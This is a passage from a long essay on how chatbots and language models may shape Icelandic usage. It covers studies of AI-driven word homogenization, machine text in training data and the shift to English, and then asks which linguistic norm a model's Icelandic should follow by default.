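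Some of this convergence is automatic, because people who accept the same suggestions end up with the same words in their texts. The participants also didn't write another text without suggestions afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether their own English had changed. Similarly, someone who has a chatbot write *mig langar* in a letter won't necessarily start saying it.

Texts can become more alike without any single one becoming poorer. With suggestions, the Indian writers' vocabulary became more varied, reaching the American level, even as their essays came to resemble everyone else's. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved people's creative writing on some measures but made their texts more alike.

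This can happen even when people write their own text and ask a model only to tidy it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert, and the researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. The students made small revisions that went in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told to make minimal edits. When asked to correct only the grammar, one model changed a student's statement that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, reversing its meaning.

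When an Icelander asks a chatbot to check the spelling of a message, the chatbot may therefore replace *mér* with *mig* and also make larger changes to the wording.

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a model. Heavy users were nearly 70 percent more likely to stay neutral. But the participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have used it more.

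### ChatGPT's favourite words in conversation

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people pick up wording from models, because nobody can paste a model's sentence into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, have since extended their study to 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026. All the episodes are in English, and software classified them as spontaneous conversation.

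The team first had GPT models polish human-written texts and noted which words became more frequent. *Delve* was at or near the top. For each word, they then built a comparison from other words that the models made neither more nor less frequent, weighted so that their combined frequency tracked the word's own frequency until ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the release, which the table shows for *delve*.

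| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise is clearest in science and technology, where it was between 22 and 63 percent, allowing for the margin of error. In education the rise narrowly missed statistical significance, and sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Other words besides *delve* were affected too. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. *Boast*, *meticulous* and *showcase* have stayed more common.

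To check whether these words would have risen anyway, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates as pretend release dates for ChatGPT and found no comparable change. The podcasts can't show how the speakers picked up the words. Some may have got *delve* from a chatbot and others from a colleague's chatbot-edited article. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a separate study of 34 such words in popular American technology and science podcasts, also found a moderate rise after 2022.

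Use of *delve* later fell. People had learned to recognise it as a chatbot word and may have avoided it, but OpenAI's newer models also used it much less. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the data can't separate their effects. Han argues that models change how often people encounter a form, but that speakers still choose whether to use it, and a form that sounds like AI can lose its appeal. *Mig langar* seems unlikely to lose its appeal this way, because careful Icelandic writers used it long before chatbots. People are more likely to ridicule an email greeting translated word for word from English.

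A rise in some words is homogenization only if their alternatives decline. In the podcasts, words that ChatGPT avoids did not become correspondingly rarer. *Mig* and *mér* compete more directly, because a speaker has to choose one or the other in a given sentence.

Yakura and colleagues tested whether individuals copy a chatbot's words by having 496 native English speakers play a picture-guessing game with one. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as *mug* instead of *cup*. After twelve rounds and three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

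Each person saw randomly chosen synonyms, so earlier preferences can't explain the difference. It is about as large as the effect other studies have found in conversations between people. But the experiment ended within minutes, and someone who says *mug* after a game about mugs may go back to *cup* within hours. The synonyms were nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the result may not apply to case endings. Icelandic researchers could run the same game with a chatbot that says either *hana vantar* or *henni vantar*, "she needs", and test the players again a month later.

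### News in 34 languages

In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) studied news writing in languages including Icelandic and Estonian. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences in each language, all from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, *emphasize* appeared 5,180 times in the model's endings and 16 times in the journalists'.

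He then took the 20 content words that the model overused most in each language and counted them in later news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24 they became 15.1 percent more common on average, while words that the model and the journalists had used equally often became 4.5 percent less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, by as much as 88.9 percent in Romanian, and less common in eight, by 33.2 percent in Persian and 22.2 percent in Korean.

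Juzek treats the link with AI as plausible but unproven. The news collection draws on different sites in different years, which could account for some of the changes, including the decreases. Some newsrooms may also have printed text that a model wrote or edited. In that case the counts would reflect how journalists work now, and their own Icelandic or Romanian might not have changed.

The favoured words had similar meanings in many languages. Verbs for "emphasize" were among them in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns for "importance" in 20 and adjectives for "innovative" in 18. Estonian had all three, while Icelandic had none. GPT may favour different words in Icelandic, but the software may also have missed some. Juzek used Stanza to reduce words to their dictionary forms, and if its Icelandic version was the one trained mostly on historical texts, it may have worked poorly on modern news.

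Preference training could explain why the same meanings recur. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) argues that if the raters mostly judged English, the words a model favours in other languages should be translations or formal near-equivalents of those it favours in English. English would then influence how often these words appear, but an Icelandic proofreader would find nothing wrong with any one of them.

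The kind of text also seems to matter, since the Korean study examined academic abstracts, while Korean news showed a fall. Researchers use models heavily. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), an overview, reports estimates that models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and modified 22 percent of the text in computer science papers.

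### Why Icelandic could react differently

Models could affect Icelandic more than English, because there is less other Icelandic text to offset their phrasing. A new word also has fewer people to spread to. If the evening news picked up an odd phrase from a chatbot, much of the country would hear it the same day.

There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Icelanders who use chatbots in English see little machine-written Icelandic. Clumsy sentences may make readers wary, and Icelanders have argued about "dative sickness" for generations, so many are willing to point out mistakes. Children also form habits about case by listening to their parents, years before they can type, whereas few American adults had firm habits about *delve*.

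Still, many people who used the dative as children dropped it as adults, so teachers, colleagues or reading must have had some influence. A chatbot that people consult every day might have a similar influence, but we can't tell from the English studies how strong it would be.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model shows which quantities matter. Suppose that a share *p* of people use the standard form, that a chatbot uses it at rate *q*, and that speakers close a fraction *a* of the gap each year. Then *p* rises each year by

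*a*(*q* − *p*)

and after *t* years it is

*q* − (*q* − *p*₀)(1 − *a*)ᵗ

where *p*₀ is the share at the start. With *p*₀ = 0.30, *q* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.05, the share rises to 0.3325 after one year and to about 0.56 after ten. A form used by a minority would become the majority form within a decade. This is an illustration and not a forecast, because nobody has measured *a* for any Icelandic form.

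*Mig langar* would change much less, because most adults already choose it. A starting share of 0.30 is closer to the share for the drifting boat example, where a third of 11-year-olds chose the standard accusative in 2001. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions, with *q* = 0.95 throughout.

| Assumptions | Share at the start | Share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
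| *a* = 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| *a* = 0.05, most people already use the form | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| *a* = 0.05, people go only halfway towards the chatbot | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The last row follows *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026), which uses the same kind of equation but lets people keep a preferred style. They move towards (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*, where *r* is the rate at which they would use the form if left alone and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly they conform to the chatbot. With *r* = 0.30 and λ = 0.5, this target is 0.625, so they never reach 0.95 however long they use the chatbot. If their preferences differ, some variety also survives.

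Thejaswi and colleagues also let the chatbot learn from its users' texts. If all users conform equally strongly, the chatbot ends up at the average of their own preferences. In the example, the chatbot's rate would fall from 0.95 to 0.30, and the speakers would follow it back to 0.30. If each person has a separate chatbot that adapts to their writing, lasting differences between people are also possible. However, developers filter what people write rather than training on an even sample of it, and then apply preference training. Both steps could keep *q* high whatever the speakers do.

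Researchers would have to measure *p*, *q* and *a* separately before trusting any of these figures for Icelandic. They could measure *p* by repeating the gap-filling test with the same people every year, on paper or aloud so that no chatbot could help. To measure *q*, they would need a sample of the Icelandic that people actually read from chatbots.

The quantity *a* is the hardest to measure. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in age and schooling, and young people tend to drop the dative as they grow up anyway. A school could randomly give some classes a chatbot that writes *mig* with *langa* and others one that writes *mér*, but parents might object. Han predicts that a sudden change in a model's usage should sometimes lead to a delayed change in people's usage. A less intrusive test would therefore be to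 wait for an update that switches a popular chatbot from one form to the other, then use yearly surveys to check whether its users make the same switch.

Even a good estimate of *a* might not stay accurate, because the people most open to influence would probably change first and the rate would then slow. If a form became known as chatbot Icelandic, *a* could turn negative.

### Machine text in later training data

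Models learn partly from the web, parts of which have been machine-generated for years. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion web sentences that have translations in at least one other language. Of these, 57.1 percent belonged to sets of translations covering three or more languages. The average set covered 4.0 languages for the ten languages with the most text and 8.6 for the ten with the least.

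Few companies would pay people to translate the same sentence into eight small languages, so such translations are probably made by machine. The sentences with the most translations were also shorter and more predictable. English sentences with versions in eight or more languages averaged 60 characters, compared with 104 for those with versions in two. The data left out sentences without translations, so the figures don't mean that over half the web is machine-translated. But anyone who collects text in a very small language will probably collect a lot of machine translation too.

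The Greenlandic Wikipedia is the clearest case. Greenlandic, the official language of Greenland, has roughly 60,000 speakers. According to a committee member's comment in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Other people had filled the site with machine-generated text, first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. This text was often nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Wikipedia's language committee accepted the proposal to close the site.

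Developers often train models on Wikipedia because, for many small languages, it is one of the few large collections of text that anyone may use. A translation program could learn from bad Greenlandic articles and produce more bad Greenlandic, which well-meaning contributors could then paste into Wikipedia. The problem extends beyond Greenlandic. In MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

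Greenlanders had not written much for the site before machine-generated text appeared there, so that text didn't drive them away. There is also no sign that the articles changed how anyone speaks Greenlandic, and readers have little reason to imitate nonsense. Text that is nearly right may be more dangerous because it's harder to filter out and easier to imitate.

*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) repeatedly trained models on uncorrected text from their predecessors and found that the output became less varied with each round. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) describes a more uneven change, in which surface features of style become more frequent while complex sentence structures disappear.

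Chance alone can cause part of the loss. If a form makes up 1 percent of cases, a random sample of 100 will lack it 37 percent of the time. A model trained only on that sample would have no examples of the form, and neither would any later model trained only on its output. The risk is greater with smaller samples, so rare forms are more likely to be lost in Icelandic than in English. *Mér langar* is too common to vanish this way, but the traditional accusative with *daga uppi*, "perish", could, because hardly anyone still uses it.

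In practice, developers mix old and new text. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) shows mathematically that training only on the previous model's output eventually leads to total collapse, in which the model gives all the probability to a single word. Mixing in enough human text can prevent this. Iceland's corpora of news, books and parliamentary speeches from before 2022 are valuable for this reason, since no chatbot wrote them. Compilers can protect that value by recording the date of each text they add.

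But old text lacks the words and usage of later years. If people copy chatbots, as the podcast study suggests, even the new text they write without help will contain some language typical of chatbots.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the danger to communities with little text, says it is still an open question how this will affect a small language inside a large multilingual model. Based on a preliminary experiment, it expects the languages of such communities to erode first. It adds that people could reduce the damage by deliberately correcting or selecting a model's output. Some developers of models for small languages, such as the Basque team, already choose to train on machine-generated text, which can work well if people then check the result.

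### Giving up Icelandic for English

In 2025 Katrín Jakobsdóttir, Iceland's prime minister until 2024, warned that Icelandic could disappear in as little as a generation. She said Icelanders were reading and speaking more English and reading less Icelandic, and that the way companies train language models was making this worse. She described young people as "absolutely surrounded by material in English".

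Worries about technology's effect on small languages predate chatbots. In *(How) Can Small Languages Survive?*, Rögnvaldsson asked his audience to imagine having a mother tongue that they could not always use even at home, because their devices didn't understand it. He was thinking of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. CFJC Today's *Icelandic language at risk; robots, computers can’t grasp it* likewise blamed English-speaking devices, along with mass tourism, for the risk to Icelandic. Chatbots now answer in Icelandic, so the danger Rögnvaldsson described has shrunk, but people may still prefer English if the answers are better or faster.

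*From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on Hakka, a Chinese language that competes with Mandarin, describes how such a preference could reinforce itself. Poor support for a language leads its speakers to switch to the larger one. They then use their own language less and may write less in it, which leaves developers with less new text for training models. The paper presents this as a plausible mechanism, not proof of decline. It adds that AI could also help people produce more in a minority language, and that public institutions could interrupt the process.

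Katrín's timescale seems too short. For Icelandic to disappear within a generation, parents would have to stop speaking it to their children, or the children would have to stop answering in it, almost everywhere and soon. More English on screens doesn't show that this is happening. Her description of the trend is more convincing. Icelandic could lose many of its uses long before it disappears, with Icelanders still speaking it at home but studying, working and looking things up in English.

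There is little data on which language Icelanders use with chatbots, and more would help. The finding that ChatGPT is the most popular model covers only Icelanders who use AI in Icelandic. A useful survey would ask a representative sample which language they used in their last few conversations and what the conversations were for. OpenAI and Anthropic could also count conversations from Iceland by language, provided they protected people's privacy.

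The survey should also record what chatbot use replaced. An Icelandic programmer who asks a chatbot for help in English was probably searching English websites before, and so uses no less Icelandic now. But a child who asks a chatbot in English why the sky is blue might otherwise have asked a grandmother in Icelandic, and so may be using less of the language.

Better Icelandic from chatbots should slow the shift to English, but it would also expose people to more machine-written Icelandic and its linguistic patterns. If Rögnvaldsson is right that the shift to English is the greater danger, the benefit outweighs the harm.

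## Which norm should be the default

People who want chatbots to write more Icelandic disagree about which Icelandic the chatbots should write. A developer could have a model follow the official standard, follow usage, prefer coined words, or match the user and the occasion. To compare these defaults, suppose one user wants a letter to a ministry that opens with "I would like to ask about a grant", and another wants a text message telling a friend "I want coffee". Suppose also that a school wants a guide to chatbots, which needs a word for "prompt", the instruction a user types. The letter and the message can both use the verb *langa*.

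| Default | Letter to a ministry | Message to a friend | Word for "prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official standard | *mig langar* | *mig langar* | a word from the reference works, if they have one |
| Usage | *mig* or *mér* | *mig* or *mér* | whatever most people say, once they agree |
| Coined words | no preference | no preference | a native word |
| User and occasion | *mig langar* | the form the user normally writes | depends on the readers |

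### The official standard

*Mig langar* is a safe choice when the model knows little about the reader, because few readers object to it. Most Icelanders find the form natural, and no official will think less of somebody for writing it, so it suits both the message and the letter. *Mér langar* in the letter could make an official think the user had little schooling, even though the user didn't choose the pronoun.

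The standard is also public and fairly predictable, at least in spelling and inflection, which people can look up. Schools teach it, so learners who copy a chatbot's sentence won't lose marks for nonstandard usage. A ministry that switches from one company's model to another's can ask both for the same Icelandic.

Defenders of the standard add that it keeps old texts readable. Rögnvaldsson, one of its main critics, agrees that written Icelandic has an unbroken continuity worth keeping. But this is an argument for keeping the inflectional system as a whole, not every prescribed case, since people who say *mér langar* have no trouble reading *mig langar* in an old book.

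Platzgummer and colleagues cite the linguist Susan Gal's view that a linguistic form gets its authority from anonymity or authenticity. An anonymous form seems to belong to nobody, while an authentic one belongs to a certain place or group. A chatbot has no home town and no age, so an anonymous form fits the answers it gives in its own name. The argument is weaker when the chatbot drafts a message to a friend, because the message goes out under the user's name.

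Some standard forms are no longer a safe default. If the message said "both the concerts were great", a model that followed the standard might write *hvorir tveggja tónleikarnir*, and the friend would probably find it odd. For the school's guide, somebody has to choose a new noun before a grammar can supply its endings.

The usual objection to a fixed standard is that it alienates young people. Rögnvaldsson argues that everyday Icelandic has changed a good deal in a century while the standard has not, so pupils need more teaching or more reading to learn it. But they read fewer books than before, and schools teach no more Icelandic. He expects pupils who have educated parents or like reading to keep mastering the standard for a while. He expects the rest to mix everyday language with occasional standard forms they haven't really mastered, and he thinks he already sees signs of this in students'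 writing.

In a later talk, Rögnvaldsson added that such pupils may conclude they don't know Icelandic, and turn to English. *Íslensk málstefna* (2021), the language council's policy, gives the same reason for treating children's own Icelandic with respect.

However, if young people see too little standard Icelandic, a chatbot that writes it would give them more. People seldom feel ignorant when they read a newspaper in standard Icelandic, but they easily can when their own sentences are marked wrong. The objection is therefore stronger against a chatbot that corrects pupils than against one that merely writes *mig langar*.

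### The critique of standard language ideology

Many sociolinguists object both to the standard's age and to standard language ideology, the idea of correctness behind the standard. They argue that a variety becomes "correct" because schools, publishers and governments back it, and that people then treat the advantage of having learned it at home as a sign of intelligence or care.

Ugwuanyi (2026) applies this critique to language models in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*. Developers collect text in which formal American and British English are overrepresented, tell raters to reward correctness and consistency, and test the models on benchmarks based on a narrow range of American English. Together, these technical-looking decisions make one variety seem neutral and the rest deviant. Ugwuanyi adds that raters from countries such as Nigeria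 and India may learn to remove their own English from the data.

Ugwuanyi's main example is the dispute over *delve*. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote on Twitter that the word was a sign that ChatGPT had written a text, and the post drew over 17 million views. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and that foreign professors already suspected them of cheating. Other commentators blamed Nigerian raters for ChatGPT's use of the word. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and found that *delve into* was most common in Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and that Nigeria was not near the top.

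The episode is better evidence of how people judge each other's English than of how models work. In Iceland, if only chatbots reliably followed the standard, a teacher might similarly suspect that a teenager who wrote *hvor við annan* ("with each other") instead of the common *við hvorn annan* had used one.

The Icelandic version of the critique is older than chatbots. In a talk at a human rights meeting in Reykjavík, *Íslenskan á ekki skilið að vera notuð til að meiða fólk* ("Icelandic does not deserve to be used to hurt people"), Rögnvaldsson (2025) collected examples of people being abused for their language. One headline announced that an education minister had been diagnosed with "dative sickness". In 1971 Halldór Halldórsson, the language council's first chairman, doubted that all Icelanders could fully master their own grammar. He thought that if people's "papa and mama" were not good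 enough, language cultivation should lift them above their parents' level. Rögnvaldsson concludes that judging people's language has often been a way of exercising power over them.

Defenders of the standard can reply that a threatened language needs a shared form more than English does. English has several standards, each with its own schools and publishers and an enormous amount of text. Icelandic's few hundred thousand speakers have to share one set of schoolbooks and one small book market.

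Kurdish shows some of what speakers lose without a shared form. It has over 40 million speakers, but they use different alphabets in different countries, which makes it harder for them to read each other's texts and for developers to build tools. Platzgummer and colleagues fear that speakers of Southern Kurdish, which has almost no digital support, will split online, with some moving to Central Kurdish and others giving up Kurdish for Persian or Arabic. They also warn against simply giving Southern Kurdish speakers tools built for Central Kurdish. This would help them in the short run, but it would rank Central Kurdish above Southern Kurdish and could endanger Southern Kurdish.

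Icelandic dialects hardly differ, so Icelanders face neither problem yet. In 2001 Kristinsson expected that this uniformity might lessen as the country's culture became more varied, and Rögnvaldsson reports that people of foreign origin now make up nearly 20 percent of the population. Newcomers benefit most from a shared form, because they need one version to learn first, but they also suffer most when people treat every departure from it as a failing.

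So the reply justifies a common form for public writing, but it gives no reason to call *mér langar* a mistake. Icelanders who say *mér* and those who say *mig* understand each other. A model can use *mig langar* in a letter to a ministry and still tell a user who asks that both forms are good Icelandic.

### Usage and the 1986 criterion

Around 1980 Icelanders argued in public about whether such disputes had right answers. The anthropologist Gísli Pálsson set off much of the argument with an article in 1979. He called people who always wanted to declare one form right and the other wrong *málveirufræðingar*, "language virologists". His side came to be called *reiðareksmenn*, people who let things drift.

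The 1986 committee then sided with usage, as the linguist Baldur Jónsson had in 1973. Rögnvaldsson quotes him as writing that the matter is simple, and that language is right if it follows the customs of the language and wrong if it breaks them.

The committee held that protecting the language includes resisting new habits by pointing out that they don't agree with current usage. The criterion is therefore fairly conservative, favoring an established form until a new one has clearly won acceptance. A developer who quoted only its first half would miss this.

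When has a new form won? Rögnvaldsson lists four conditions that people have proposed, all of which a form must meet:

- It appeared at least 20 years ago.
- It has begun to appear in writing.
- A fair number of people use it.
- Children who acquire it keep it as adults.

He counts at least a hundred classic "errors" that schoolbooks condemn, many of which often appeared in national school tests, and thinks most or all of them meet the conditions.

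*Mér langar* easily meets the first three conditions, but the fourth is less certain. Most of the children who used the dative with *langa* in 1980–81 had apparently dropped it by middle age. Rögnvaldsson seems to consider it enough that a form is not confined to children. If the fourth condition requires most children who acquire a form to keep it, *mér langar* probably fails.

The 20-year condition would be useful for language models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so an expression it introduced could not count as usage before late 2042. Without a delay like this, a model could make an odd phrase common, and its developer could then cite the phrase's frequency as a reason to keep it.

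Rögnvaldsson accepts the 1986 criterion, but he doesn't think that all forms are equally good or that Icelanders can do without a standard. Teachers need a standard to teach. He wants to move it towards the language that ordinary people speak and write, though not necessarily all the way, and without breaking the continuity of written Icelandic. This means deciding which common usages the standard should accept and which it shouldn't, and giving reasons for both.

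Rögnvaldsson gives some reasons in his later talk. He would resist changes that make the language of earlier generations harder to understand, reduce the variety of the language, or upset the foundations of its grammar. He thinks none of the changes now under way does any of this, though growing English influence needs watching. A developer could follow this advice by accepting *mér langar* and the new passive while rejecting email greetings translated word for word from English.

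*Mig langar* and *mér langar* are both right by this criterion, but the model has to write one of them. A developer could choose the form that the fewest people find unnatural. Based on the 2005–07 survey, the model would then write *mig* with *langa*. But with *hlakka til*, "look forward to", it would write the nonstandard *mig hlakkar til*, even to a ministry, because more participants accepted the accusative than the standard nominative. A strict reader would notice, and the survey doesn't show how many people would hold the form against a stranger, because it measured only what they find natural.

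A more practical objection is that "usage" in the training data is largely edited text. A model that follows the frequencies in newspapers, laws and books is partly following proofreaders' choices, even if its developer describes the policy as following usage. This hardly matters for the letter to the ministry, where careful writing is the relevant usage, but it matters a great deal for the message to a friend.

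Developers can use surveys and recorded conversation to correct the frequencies for *langa* and a few other well-studied verbs, but linguists have not surveyed most of the choices a model makes. In practice, a developer who promised to follow usage would follow editors on those choices.

Usage can't yet settle which word to use for "prompt". Under the 20-year condition, neither the English word nor any native replacement could yet count as established in the chatbot sense. But a recommendation can do the most good at this stage, because few people have formed a habit.

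### Coined words

Language councils have long tried to fill such gaps. Earlier rules from Alþingi required the Icelandic council to collect new words, help people choose and coin them, and try to track which ones came into use. The council could publish a word but could not make people use it. A widely used chatbot can offer and explain the word just when someone needs it, thousands of times a day. The experiment in which players picked up a chatbot's choice between *mug* and *cup* suggests that people could adopt new words this way, at least for a few minutes.

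The school's guide could use the noun *birt*, "prompt", and the verb *at birta*, which are already on the Faroese Language Council's list of new words. The Centre for Language Technology (2024) in the Faroe Islands encourages people to use these words and to make a habit of writing their prompts in Faroese. A chatbot that wrote *birt* whenever it explained prompting would probably reach more Faroese speakers than the centre can.

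If developers do nothing, a model is likely to spread loanwords while the native alternatives are still little known. *Are Language Models Borrowing-Blind?* (2025) reports earlier work in which language models and translation systems systematically preferred loanwords. The systems gave lower probabilities to native alternatives and translated worse when researchers replaced loanwords with native words.

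One objection is that readers won't understand a word nobody uses. Parents who read only the native word for "prompt" in the school's guide could not easily look for help in English. The writer can solve this by adding the English word in brackets at first use, as Icelandic textbooks could do with any new term.

The meaning of a native word can also be easier to work out. Kim and colleagues found that adding an example sentence for a Korean word improved models' scores by 13 points for words coined by institutions, but by 20 or 21 points for other new words. They explain that context helps most when a word's meaning is hardest to infer from its form. The test measured models, but a reader who knows the parts of a compound has the same advantage.

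Transparency has a drawback, which Rögnvaldsson illustrates with words for groups of people. Gay Icelanders turned *hommi*, once very negative, into an ordinary word. He thinks this was possible because *hommi* is a loanword with no relatives in Icelandic. The older *kynvillingur* could never have lost its negative sense, because everyone hears *villa*, "error", in it. Deaf people similarly use the loanword *döff*, since the native *heyrnarlaus*, "without hearing", describes them by what they lack.

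A model that always preferred native words would therefore sometimes choose the more hurtful one. But Rögnvaldsson also gives an example in favour of coining words. Non-binary Icelanders lacked words for themselves until Samtökin '78, Iceland's queer association, held its first competition for new words in 2015. Several new words, including *kvár*, a noun for a non-binary person, have since come into some use and entered dictionaries. Both groups chose their own words, and their choice seems a better guide than whether a word is native.

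A developer who prefers coined words also has to stop the model from inventing its own. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025) found that two models translating into Irish produced plausible words that don't exist, mostly in technical fields. These words seemed to follow Irish rules of word formation. The paper discusses whether such forms could help where Irish lacks terms, and quotes a commentator who prefers "broken Irish" to "smart English".

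The commentator has a point about conversation, but a school's guide needs a word that other people also know. If models invent words, one user may get one word for "prompt" and the next user another, even if both are well formed. Models would do better to suggest candidates and let people choose. Icelanders can do this on a website that Einarsson (2026) built and describes in *Heimasíða fyrir nýyrða- og íðorðasmíði*. Anyone can propose Icelandic words and translations of technical terms there, and users rate the proposals. A developer could tell a model to use only coined words that appear in a dictionary or are rated highly on such a site.

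Even then, the preference makes sense only where the language has no settled word. Replacing the loan verb *læka* with *líka* in the message to a friend would sound odd to people who have used *læka* for years. The preference would do more damage in Luxembourgish, which takes much of its modern vocabulary from French, German and English. *Do LLMs Know What Luxembourgish Borrows?* (2026) stresses that it matters whether language tools recognise established borrowings as Luxembourgish words or treat them as errors.

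### Matching the user and the occasion

The remaining option is to vary the default by text. The model would write *mig langar* to the ministry, use the sender's own form in the message to a friend, and choose a word for "prompt" that suits the school's readers. If it couldn't tell what the user wanted, it could write one version and mention the other below the text.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans when a model should use African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammatical patterns. For each of seven situations, they could choose standard English, AAE, automatic detection of the user's variety, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. Most preferred standard English or the switch. Standard English was the favourite for completing emails, while automatic detection was more acceptable in text messages.

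The participants came from an online panel, and 81 of the 104 had at least some college education, so other speakers of AAE may want something else. In a survey of 327 speakers of German dialects, which Platzgummer and colleagues discuss, respondents cared more about being able to use dialect with a machine than about having it reply in dialect. An Icelander may likewise want a chatbot to understand *mér langar* without wanting it to use the phrase itself.

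Models don't match their users' language variety unless developers make them. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. They wrote the same requests in standard American English and in several other varieties, then measured how much the replies differed. On their scale, 0 means the replies don't differ at all and 1 means they differ as much as the requests do. For British spelling, one model fell from 0.171 after the first stage of training to 0.058 after preference training. For African American English, the same model scored only 0.022 at the start and close to zero later.

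The model could still produce AAE. When Kou and colleagues asked it to reply in the user's variety, it used AAE features at 57 percent of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1 percent when they didn't ask. A developer who wanted an Icelandic model to write *mér langar* to the right people might similarly find that the model could produce the form but rarely did so unprompted.

A model that tries to match a user's variety can easily caricature it. Ugwuanyi reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, asked for an academic abstract in Nigerian English, exaggerated its features and borrowed heavily from Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language that nobody would use for such a text. An Icelandic model that noticed *mér langar* might take the writer for a teenager and add slang like *næs* and *kúl* to its reply.

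Good examples reduce the risk. When Sandoval and colleagues gave three models a few samples of authentic AAE, Black American raters found the models' continuations about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and did not find them mocking.

Kou and colleagues tried to train a small model to match users' dialect to the right degree. When they rewarded it only for using dialect, it used too much. In one version, its replies to users of Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, contained the trained dialect features at ten times the rate of the users' own messages, measured per opportunity to use them. It also inserted dialect into replies to people who had written standard English.

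The researchers then added pairs of answers that taught the model to prefer moderate dialect to exaggerated dialect, and to reply in standard English to users who wrote it. The Singlish replies now used dialect at 79 percent of the users' rate, and users of standard English got almost no dialect. But AAE replies reached only 17 percent of the users' rate, and the model still produced some dialect when explicitly asked for standard English. The method had much less effect on a larger model. Calibrated matching therefore looks possible but not yet dependable, and an Icelandic developer would have to test it from scratch.

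Matching is also risky for learners. Somebody who has picked up *mér langar* from workmates and practises with a chatbot would get the same form back, and might then use it in a language test and lose marks. The chatbot could show alternatives instead, writing *mig langar* and adding that many Icelanders say *mér*. Such a note would be out of place in a text message to a friend.

The user's own usage and the occasion can also call for different forms. Suppose a teenager who writes *mér langar* asks the chatbot for the letter to the ministry. Matching the teenager's usage would put *mér* in a letter where the occasion calls for *mig*. The occasion should count for more, because an official will read the letter and the teenager presumably wants the grant. The American participants' preference for standard English in emails supports this, although those emails would have been in their own names.

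### Correcting a text and writing one

All four defaults concern text that the model writes from scratch. Users who supply their own text have already chosen between *mig* and *mér*, even if they didn't think about it. The model should change that choice only if there is a better reason than that it would have written something else.

Models don't always follow such choices. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the beginning of a text in AAE, "But I ain't doing no dishes", and two continuations. Five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room", though only the second matches the dialect of the opening. An Icelandic phone that suggested *mig langar* to somebody who had just written *mér vantar* ("I need", also nonstandard) would do the same thing on a smaller scale. Completing somebody's sentence is closer to correcting it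 than to writing from scratch, because the result should sound like the person who began it.

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that a model which "corrects" AAE into standard English reinforces the idea that AAE is broken. Correcting *mér langar* to *mig langar* could do the same in Icelandic, particularly if the user is a child who says *mér langar* at home. A chatbot can write *mig langar* in its own answers without judging anyone's Icelandic, but changing a child's *mér* to *mig* under the heading "errors" marks the child's Icelandic as wrong.

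But many people ask for corrections because they want to know what a strict reader would object to. Leaving *mér* in a job application without comment, out of respect for the applicant's Icelandic, could lose them the job. It would also deprive them of a choice, as would changing it without telling them.

A model can avoid both problems by treating mistakes and disputed forms differently. It can correct *fersk hrein vindur*, "fresh clean wind" with the wrong endings, because no group of native speakers says it. As the language council's policy implies, it should leave the disputed form *mér langar* in place and mention the standard *mig* only if the text is formal. If the user has asked for standard Icelandic, or for a letter that no official could fault, the model should change *mér* to *mig* and say so.

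Learners need a slightly different rule, since they often can't tell a disputed form from a mistake. A chatbot that corrects a learner's *mér langar* should add that Icelanders say it too, so that the learner doesn't start correcting native speakers.

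## Who may decide a model's linguistic defaults

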